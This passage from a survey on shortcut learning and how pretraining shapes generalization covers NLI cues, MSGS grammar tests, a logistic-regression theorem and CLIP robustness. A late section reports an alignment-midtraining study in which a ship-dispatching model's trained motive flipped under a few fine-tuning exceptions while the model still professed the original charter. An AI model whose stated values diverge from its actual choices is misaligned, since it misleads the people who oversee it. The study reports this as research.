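All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs when the cues remained, and the seven tested with only nouns and verbs kept less when the cues were gone. The pairs were new, so memorized answers can't explain this. Model size made little difference, since on MNLI itself OLMo 3 had an *R* of 68 with 7 billion parameters and 70 with 32 billion. Without nouns, only Grok 4.7 did about as well on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool models, as on MNLI. It was also the only model that reasoned before answering, but its result covers just 400 items per task.

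These results show that the models have learned the cues, but not that the cues cause many mistakes in normal use. With the nouns deleted, relying on "not" is sensible. HANS is a harder test because the full sentences are available and the shortcut contradicts their meaning. The comparison of the two styles is also imperfect, because the hypotheses without cues were longer and a single volunteer had checked most of the pairs.

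### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Fine-tuning can also create new shortcuts in a language model that has trained on trillions of tokens. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence patterns, which they define as sequences of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, writing each type of fact in its own pattern. A fact about a country always took a form like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then tested the models on the facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case.

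| Wording of the test sentence | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

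Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy, and the largest model was affected just as much. Replacing words with their antonyms had little effect as long as the usual pattern remained, so the models made little use of the sentence's claim about the two things.

This setup resembles the robot datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints. Each type of fact appeared in only one pattern, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted a rule linking the type of fact to the pattern. OLMo-2's pretraining data presumably contained many of these facts in varied sentences, but that variety did not stop the model from relying on the link.

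Two details weaken the conclusion that the models relied on grammar alone. Random words in the right pattern mostly failed, so the models must also have used something about the wording. Every pattern also expresses just a vague association, so the pattern may be the only clue to whether the expected answer is, say, a person's birthplace or occupation. Some of the drop could therefore come from questions that no longer had one clear answer.

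Shaib and colleagues also tested for the problem in models they had not fine-tuned. When asked whether a tweet was positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar patterns and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36. On an NLI dataset, Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models.

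The way the study sorted the patterns is a more serious problem. For each question, it counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if the model answered wrongly. It then reworded the prompts and compared the two groups. Any model sensitive to phrasing would do worse on the unfamiliar group, even if it had never linked a pattern to a subject. Sorting the patterns by how often they occur with each subject in the training data would avoid this, and it could be done for OLMo-2, whose fine-tuning data is public.

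## RoBERTa trained on sentences that fit two rules at once

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by generating the training sentences themselves, so that they know which rules fit. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models that had been pretrained on different amounts of text. For every fine-tuning sentence, a rule about grammar and a rule about surface wording gave the same label. The researchers then tested which rule each model followed on sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

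### A rule about verbs and a rule about "the"

In one task, the label is 1 if the main verb is in its "ing" form. In the training data, the sentences labelled 1 are also the only ones that contain "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
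| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

All four sentences contain exactly one verb ending in "ing", so a model can't apply the grammatical rule just by looking for those letters. It has to work out that "hating" is the main verb of the first sentence, while "destroying" in the second belongs to a clause inside the sentence. The other rule only requires checking for the word "the", which takes no knowledge of grammar.

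The two training sentences also fit a third rule. The main verb comes first in both, so a model could check whether the first verb ends in "ing". The main verb comes last in the test sentences, so a model that used the first verb would get both of them wrong and give the same answers as a model that used the word "the".

Control tasks help exclude this possibility. The researchers fine-tuned each model on data where only one feature predicted the label, then tested it on sentences with new structures. A model that passes the control task for main verbs can find the main verb in an unfamiliar kind of sentence. If it then relies on "the" in the ambiguous task, this is probably because it is biased toward that rule, not because it can't represent the other one.

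### Twenty tasks and one score

The full test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 ambiguous tasks. It also has nine control tasks, one per feature.

| Grammatical features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb is in its "ing" form | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" | The first word is "the" |
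| The sentence has an adjective | "The" comes before "a" |
| The sentence is like "Sue is eager to sleep" and not like "Sue is likely to sleep" | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |
| | The Sentence Has Capitals Like This |

The two sentences about Sue look alike, but "eager" describes Sue and "likely" describes the event of Sue sleeping.

Warstadt and colleagues measured each model's preference by its linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule on the test sentences. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and let *FP* and *FN* be the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0. Then

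score = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. When the test set has equally many sentences of each label and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the model's accuracy. An accuracy of 85% then gives 0.7, the score a model needed to pass a control task.

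The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The text came from Wikipedia and self-published books, in about the same proportions for each size. They also tested the public RoBERTa Base, which they estimated was pretrained on 30 billion words. They tried three learning rates for every task, for a total of 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

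### Knowing a feature and preferring it

Models learned to represent the features early. Most did almost perfectly on most control tasks, even after little pretraining. But models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks about adjectives and about "eager" and "likely".

The models needed far more text to prefer the grammatical features. All the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words favored the surface rules overall. Only RoBERTa Base chose the grammatical rules with some regularity, and it still often chose the surface ones.

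The fine-tuning data was equally ambiguous for all 13 models, so it can't explain why RoBERTa Base behaved differently. Pretraining changed which rule the model preferred without ruling out either. This is clearer than it was for CLIP, whose web data might contain pictures of cows on sand captioned "cow". Wikipedia doesn't label sentences 1 or 0 according to their main verbs, so no amount of it could contradict the rule about "the".

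The fine-tuning data also doesn't make the grammatical rule correct. Someone who wanted a detector for the word "the" could have supplied the same training sentences, and RoBERTa Base would often have learned the wrong rule for their purpose. Warstadt and colleagues call the grammatical preference helpful because it suits most of the tasks people give to language models.

The preference also varied between pairs of features. Most models chose grammar over sentence length, even with little pretraining, but they strongly favored capitalization over grammar. RoBERTa Base was the only model that usually chose grammar over the presence of "the". Some of this variation may reflect how easy each feature is to detect. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran other models 20 times on each pair, reports that length was the hardest surface feature to detect and irregular verbs were the easiest grammatical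 feature. A model that ignores length may therefore just be bad at counting words. The average score depends a good deal on which surface features the test includes.

### Breaking the tie

Real training data often contains a few exceptions to a shortcut. To imitate this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 exceptions. In the task about main verbs, for example, changing "the vase" to "some vase" in the first training sentence and keeping the label 1 would create an exception.

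| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which models switched to the grammatical rules |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way with no exceptions |

The differences were sometimes larger for a single pair of rules. When irregular verbs competed with capitalization, RoBERTa Base needed 10 exceptions to follow the grammatical rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the surface rule but never followed the grammatical one.

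These trials agree with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps a model learn from rare exceptions. RoBERTa Base also sometimes chose the grammatical rule in the trials without exceptions, where the fine-tuning data supported both rules equally. Tu and colleagues saw little sign of this on HANS, perhaps because the feature there is more complicated. Whether one sentence implies another depends on grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they prefer such a feature.

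It isn't clear whether the amount of text or its variety produced the preference. Up to 1 billion words, the mixture of sources stayed the same and only the amount grew, although a larger sample also contains more kinds of sentence. Between 1 billion and 30 billion words, where the preference for grammar first became noticeable, the data grew and also gained news, other web pages and stories. Differences in model size are less of a problem, since only the models pretrained on 1 million words were smaller than RoBERTa Base.

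### The same test with 2 trillion tokens

If more pretraining text steadily strengthened the preference, much larger models should score close to 1. The first BabyLM Challenge, a competition held in 2023 to train language models on at most 100 million words, provides a partial check. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report scores on six of the 20 MSGS pairs, for competitors and for two models with far more pretraining:

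| Model | Pretraining text | Average of six pairs | Main verb against "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | −0.77 |
| RoBERTa Base | About 30 billion words | −0.37 | −0.95 |
| OPT-125M, a baseline | 100 million words | −0.39 | −0.76 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | −0.32 |

Llama 2 was trained on far more text than RoBERTa Base, and on a wide range of it, but it still favored the surface rules on average. The two models with a positive average, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, were each trained on only 100 million words. ELC-BERT has a modified architecture and went through its text more than 450 times. Contextualizer's developers combined each passage with different surrounding passages 40 times and partly sorted the text from easy to hard. Seeing the same words in more varied contexts might help, but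 the developers also changed the order of the text, so the score isn't enough to confirm this.

RoBERTa Base's −0.95 conflicts with the 2020 study, in which it usually relied on grammar rather than "the". Its scores on the other two pairs involving "the", 0.46 and 0.36, agree with the earlier result. The challenge's organizers had removed sentences containing words that were rare in the competition's training text, and they used their own fine-tuning settings. Either change could affect the score when a model's preference is weak. The six pairs also leave out sentence length and capitalization, the surface features that models had relied on least and most, so the two sets of averages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results make it hard to believe that more pretraining text reliably produces a preference for grammar.

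Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the large majority of entries in the first challenge favored surface rules. For the second and third challenges, their overview lists only tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. These tests measure what a model has learned about grammar, but not whether it would use what it learned when an easier rule also fits.

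### Which kind of text teaches sentence structure

Other researchers have varied the kind of text as well as the amount. In their task, the model turns a statement into a question, so "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" This example fits both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can't swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Linguists call the correct rule hierarchical, because it depends on how clauses nest inside each other, and the other rule linear, because it depends only on word order.

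In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) pretrained models on different collections of text, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 examples that fit both rules. The table gives the share of new questions in which each model moved the correct auxiliary to the front.

| Pretraining text | Words | Correct auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 0.73 |
| Web pages | 100 million | 0.67 |
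| Web pages and speech to children | 105 million | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 0.20 |

Models pretrained on web pages did much better than models pretrained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, possibly because the web is more varied. But models pretrained on speech to children did best of all with a twentieth of the words, which variety can't explain. The simplified-English edition of Wikipedia also led to better results than the ordinary edition. Mueller and Linzen therefore credit simple language, which repeats the same words in many short sentences and may make sentence structure easier to learn.

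Adding speech to children as a second source didn't help either. It slightly lowered both scores, though Mueller and Linzen do not consider the drops significant. The added speech made up less than 5% of each mixture, so it may have had too little influence. Mueller and Linzen suggest training on the simple language first, and on the larger collection only once the model prefers the hierarchical rule.

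More text of one kind didn't always help. The same design scored 0.46 after 10 million words of Wikipedia, more than it did after 100 million, and needed 1 billion to get past 0.5. But Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so chance may have affected any of these scores. The task also mattered, since models pretrained on any of the five collections in the table were at least 98% accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones. The architecture had a large effect too, and adding layers helped more than widening them.

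Later studies that Bazin and colleagues review disagree about whether models learn grammar better from speech to children than from other text. One model design learned as much grammar from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as from the same amount of speech to children, while another experiment found an advantage for a mixture of mostly speech. Models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance at judging questions. These models judged sentences directly, without fine-tuning on examples that fit two rules, so their results don't contradict Mueller and Linzen's, but they do make it less likely that simple language is enough on its own.

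### Diversity without better rules

Natural datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of diversity. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 items, which let them control the structure of every sentence. The models learned to turn statements into questions and, at the same time, to copy other statements unchanged. Every training example for the question task fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule.

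Which rule the models used for questions depended on the statements they were trained to copy. Some statements were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that the cats chase barks". Others put the extra clause at the end, as in "The cats chase the dog that barks". Without center-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored it. Copying a statement doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so these statements couldn't contradict the linear rule for questions. As with RoBERTa, other data changed which rule the models favored without ruling out either one.

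Qin and colleagues then kept the number of copied statements at 50,000 and varied how many different sentence structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, the models handled the familiar ones but learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the test questions fluctuated during training, and runs that differed only in their random seed ended with different results. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

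However, diversity can also lead models to learn the wrong rule. In another set of experiments, 99% of the copied statements had the extra clause at the end and only 1% were center-embedded. Making that 1% more diverse led the models to learn the linear rule, which gets every test question wrong. Qin and colleagues explain that a model can memorize a few structures, but many structures push it toward a single rule that covers them all. The most common kind of sentence determines which rule it learns. In these experiments, diversity stopped models from memorizing but didn't ensure that they used the intended feature.

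The benefit of diversity may also depend on how long training lasts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many templates artificial facts appeared in, then tested models on facts in unfamiliar templates. High diversity gave the best results only with enough training, and an intermediate level worked better when training was short. Models trained on data with little diversity developed poor internal features, and retraining just the output layer on diverse data did not repair them.

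### Carrying a preference into new text

A preference learned in pretraining is useful only if it carries over to new data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one does, using subject-verb agreement. In "The dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with "dogs", not with the nearer noun, "donkey". Such sentences contradict the linear rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun.

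The researchers trained small language models on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in one of four languages. One version of the text included many sentences that favored the hierarchical rule, and the other left them out. They then trained all the models on English without such sentences, keeping the main layers of the network fixed, and measured how often the models preferred the correct verb in artificial English sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the sentences favoring the hierarchical rule added to this accuracy.

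| First language | Vocabulary shared between the stages | No vocabulary shared |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | −0.26 |

The best models reached only about 61%. In the condition with no shared vocabulary, the researchers gave every English word a new code in the second stage, so a model already trained on English had to relearn the words. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though the grammar was identical. Sharing just 1,000 vocabulary items restored it. On a smaller test made from natural sentences, only training on English first gave a clear gain.

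So the models had learned something tied to particular words rather than a general preference for hierarchical rules that they could apply to any language. The RoBERTa experiments would not have revealed this limitation, because Warstadt and colleagues made sure that every word stem in their test sentences also appeared in the pretraining text.

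## Pretrained models fine-tuned on biased data

The RoBERTa models followed a preference from pretraining when the fine-tuning sentences fit both rules, but a small share of exceptions could override it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a version of this pattern for logistic regression, then tested whether image models behave the same way. They conclude that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but does not correct biases in that data.

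### The part of the weights that fine-tuning can't change

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. If *x* is the list of features and *w* the list of weights, the total is *w*·*x*. The model answers +1 when the total is positive and −1 when it is negative. Training looks for the weights that minimize

*L*(*w*) = Σ log[1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)]

where *y* is an example's label and the sum runs over all the fine-tuning examples. Gradient descent starts from some weights *w*₀, which may be random or come from pretraining, and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss.

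The theorem assumes that the fine-tuning inputs do not vary in every possible direction, so they all lie in a smaller subspace *W*. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then ends at

final weights = *w*\* + (the part of *w*₀ orthogonal to *W*)

The term *w*\* lies within *W* and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The other term is the starting weights minus their component in *W*.

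The proof uses the fact that each gradient descent step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. These inputs all lie in *W*, so no step can change the part of the weights orthogonal to *W*. Within *W*, the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. For a new input in *W*, the orthogonal part adds nothing to *w*·*x*, so pretraining can't affect the prediction.

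The loss has no minimum if some weights label every training example correctly. Doubling those weights makes the model more confident and lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing. Noisy labels can prevent this, because more confidence raises the loss on the examples the model gets wrong.

### Two features that always agree

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let the first feature be the animal's shape and the second the ground, so a cow on grass is (1, 1) and a camel on sand is (−1, −1). Suppose that about 88% of the labels are correct. The loss is then lowest when the two weights add up to 2, because a total of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The data varies only along the direction (1, 1), so it fixes *w*\* = (1, 1). A cow on sand is (1, −1), and the model's answer for it depends on where training started:

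| Starting weights | Part orthogonal to the data | Final weights | Total for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2: "cow" |
| (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | −2: "camel" |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0: undecided |

All three models fit the fine-tuning data equally well. One uses only the intended feature, one uses only the spurious feature, and one uses both.

If the fine-tuning data also includes some cows on sand and camels on grass, again with 88% of the labels correct, it spans both directions and all three models end at (2, 0). In this setting, pretraining determines the learned rule only in directions that the fine-tuning data does not span.

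The theorem sets no minimum number of exceptions, but rare exceptions make training slow. If they make up 0.2% of the data, gradient descent moves roughly 500 times more slowly in the direction that separates the features than in the direction they share. This could be one reason BERT kept improving on HANS long after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

Pretraining can also give a model the wrong starting point, like (0, 2) in the table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which a model pretrained on ImageNet was still highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset with no tennis-ball class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

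### Tints, label frequencies and upside-down pictures

To see whether real networks follow this pattern, the researchers compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, none had effective robustness above 1.80%, although the largest had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

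They then created four shifts by editing or resampling ImageNet:

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's own tint, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label frequency | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the rest 80% | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
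| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Two pretrained models, CLIP and AugReg, were fine-tuned and compared with a model of the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the in-support shifts but a substantial amount to the out-of-support ones.

The two tint shifts make the best comparison because their test images have the same random tints. The pretrained models performed well on unfamiliar tints, but pretraining barely helped when the fine-tuning data linked tints to classes.

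Pretraining did help in one case, when 90% of the fine-tuning images had their class's own tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolate better from the few randomly tinted images. This fits Tu and colleagues' findings on counterexamples. The theorem doesn't predict this benefit, because in logistic regression even rare exceptions eventually make the starting weights irrelevant.

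### Dividing the natural test sets

The researchers also split three natural test sets into in-support and out-of-support images, using their classifier that distinguishes training images from test images. They counted an image as in-support if it was at least a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted dataset.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
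| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images. Those images were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The advantage shrank but remained large.

ImageNetV2 fits this pattern less well. Pretraining helped little on either part, even though the classifier placed four fifths of the images outside the support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images are harder but don't require extrapolation. That is plausible because the two parts look alike, but it means that pretraining won't necessarily help on images labeled out-of-support.

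"Extrapolation" here means only going beyond ImageNet, the fine-tuning data, since many of the pretrained models had already trained on sketches from the web.

### Sixty-four pictures of women

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning data may need to be unbiased but not very varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the CelebA dataset, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave very little effective robustness over training from scratch, although many zero-shot models did fairly well on CelebA's worst group.

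The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change only the hair color, from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Fine-tuning CLIP on the 64 original and edited pictures made it more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, and it still had high overall accuracy. Models trained from scratch on pictures made this way were also robust, but they needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

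This result fits the theorem. Every picture shows a woman, so gender can't help predict hair colour, and the data doesn't determine how the model should treat men. The model has to learn that from pretraining, and the pretrained model did generalize to men better than models trained from scratch. A set of unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

Reducing bias and pretraining seem to correct different mistakes. In one test, models had to classify satellite images from later years than their training data and do well in every region of the world. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the final layer on data that gave each region equal weight. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and combining them worked best.

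*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger pretrained models consistently had higher worst-group accuracy on MNLI and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte (2024) also found that larger pretrained models helped, but only when the classes were balanced appropriately in training. These more favorable results are compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' conclusion, because worst-group accuracy also reflects general skill, which the effective robustness measure subtracts.

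### From logistic regression to networks

The theorem motivates the claim about support but doesn't prove it, because the theorem divides inputs by subspace, while the experiments divide them by support. Suppose the cow and camel data included some close-ups with no ground visible, such as (1, 0). Together with (1, 1), these would span both directions. Under the theorem, the data would then determine the answer for a cow on sand, even though no cow on sand ever appears. A neural network isn't restricted to weighted sums, so it could still fit the same data with different rules.

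Large networks also often fit every training example, which violates the assumption that the loss has a minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the weights of logistic regression then grow forever, and their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that this direction doesn't depend on the starting weights.

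The influence of pretraining can still last a long time, because the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps. In the two-feature example without label noise, weights that start at (2, 0) pass through (6, 4) and (12, 10). The difference between them stays at 2, so the model always calls (1, −1) a cow. If the sand is slightly more prominent, as in (1, −1.2), the answer changes to "camel" once the weights pass (12, 10). At a learning rate of 1, reaching that point would take more than a billion steps.

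Networks with more than one layer can change their features as well as how they weigh them. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple network in which each feature's overall weight is built from products of weights in two layers. Fine-tuning keeps what the first layer learned but starts with a new output layer. Let *b* be the overall weight that pretraining gave a feature, and *c* the scale of the network's weights before pretraining. If both layers began at the same scale and the new output weights start near zero, their formula implies that two features that always agree receive final weights in proportion to

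*c* + √(*c*² + *b*²)

Suppose pretraining gave the animal a weight of 2 and the ground a weight of 0, and the fine-tuning data again requires the weights to add up to 2. With *c* = 0.01, the final weights are about (1.98, 0.02), so the network keeps relying on the animal. With *c* = 100, they are almost exactly (1, 1), and pretraining has hardly any effect. Pretraining can therefore affect what a network learns from ambiguous data, but whether it does also depends on how the network began. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalization in image networks and in transformers trained on arithmetic.

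### Same pretraining data, different results

If the starting weights matter, two models pretrained on the same data could extrapolate differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to learn a map from the statements.

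The pretrained models were fine-tuned on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups. The median model got 89% of the unmixed questions right, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining run.

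Yang and Park also showed that the models' internal encodings were responsible for the difference in accuracy. Training two poor models to match a good model's encodings raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%, whereas training them to match its outputs left their accuracy at about 7%.

The variety of the pretraining data also mattered. When no pretraining statement connected the Americas with the rest of the world, none of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 20%, and adding the missing connections after pretraining didn't fix this. But pretraining on mixed statements was usually not enough, since 216 of the 278 models pretrained this way also failed to generalize by the researchers' standard.

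### When fine-tuning erases robustness

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned the whole network and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on ordinary data. With a low learning rate or few passes through the data, CLIP kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint shift, because it stayed close to its zero-shot starting point. Those settings generally gave lower accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so the researchers consider them unreasonable in practice. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models can also help against dataset bias, because the zero-shot model never trained on the biased data.

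Fine-tuning can also do far more damage than teaching a model one shortcut. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models separately on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested them on the other seven. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those other versions, in percentage points. The models in it share an architecture and were all trained on ImageNet's labels before this fine-tuning.

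| First pretraining data | Whole network fine-tuned | Final layer only | Weights averaged with the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.9 |
| ImageNet-21k | −5.5 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | −38.0 | −2.0 | −16.0 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −17.9 |

The models with the most varied pretraining data were the most robust on average before fine-tuning and the least robust after it. Zero-shot CLIP models showed a similar trend with the amount of pretraining data. After fine-tuning, a small CLIP model lost 7.3 points if it was pretrained on LAION-100M, 23.8 if on LAION-400M and 33.0 if on LAION-2B.

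The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. With a different optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model in the table lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, though it and OpenAI's model were still the least robust. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the small LAION-2B model to recognize types of car, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 66.6% to 6.8%. The model had lost much of its general ability to classify images, so a newly learned spurious feature is unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse.

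Small fine-tuning sets made the damage worse, which may help explain why Ramanujan and colleagues had found that more pretraining data improved robustness on wildlife photographs. Not every study finds that fine-tuning sacrifices robustness for accuracy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven fine-tuning methods on six datasets and found that robustness to shifted data closely followed ordinary accuracy.

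*StarFT* (2025) targets the bias more directly by adding spurious cues to the text descriptions of the classes and penalizing CLIP during fine-tuning if its responses to them move away from the zero-shot model's. The paper reports that this recovers robustness that ordinary fine-tuning loses. In robotics, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies reporting almost no forgetting in pretrained policies had not checked whether the policies stayed robust under changed conditions.

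### Language models with two possible motives

Developers of language models now try to use pretraining to determine behaviour that the fine-tuning data leaves ambiguous. In midtraining, they continue pretraining on documents that describe the behaviour they want, then fine-tune on examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning data could end up with different values depending on their midtraining documents.

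*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels the two-feature example. A language model had to assign ships to trade routes. Its midtraining documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximized profit. In the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the motives conflicted, and repeated the experiment after replacing 164 examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive.

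| Motive in the midtraining documents | Choices that followed it, all examples ambiguous | Choices that followed it, 2% favoring the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

As in the theorem, the earlier training determined the choice when the data was ambiguous, but a few exceptions largely overrode that training. When asked in conversation, the model trained on the charter still endorsed it about as often as before, so its stated motive didn't reveal the change.

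However, midtraining did not always determine what models learned from ambiguous data. With another model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning (which rewards a model's own answers) without written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, the models mostly chose profit regardless of their midtraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that the effects of midtraining on misaligned documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

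## Later dates and zero-probability prompts: conditions outside all the training data

The researchers who trained the ship-dispatching model could write cases in which its two motives conflicted, and they could have added as many as they liked to the training data. Some other conditions can't be added in advance. One is the future, the condition Goodman used, because every training set ends on some date. Another is an input with zero probability in the source of the data, such as a string that breaks a rule every training string follows.

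### Image-text models on later pictures

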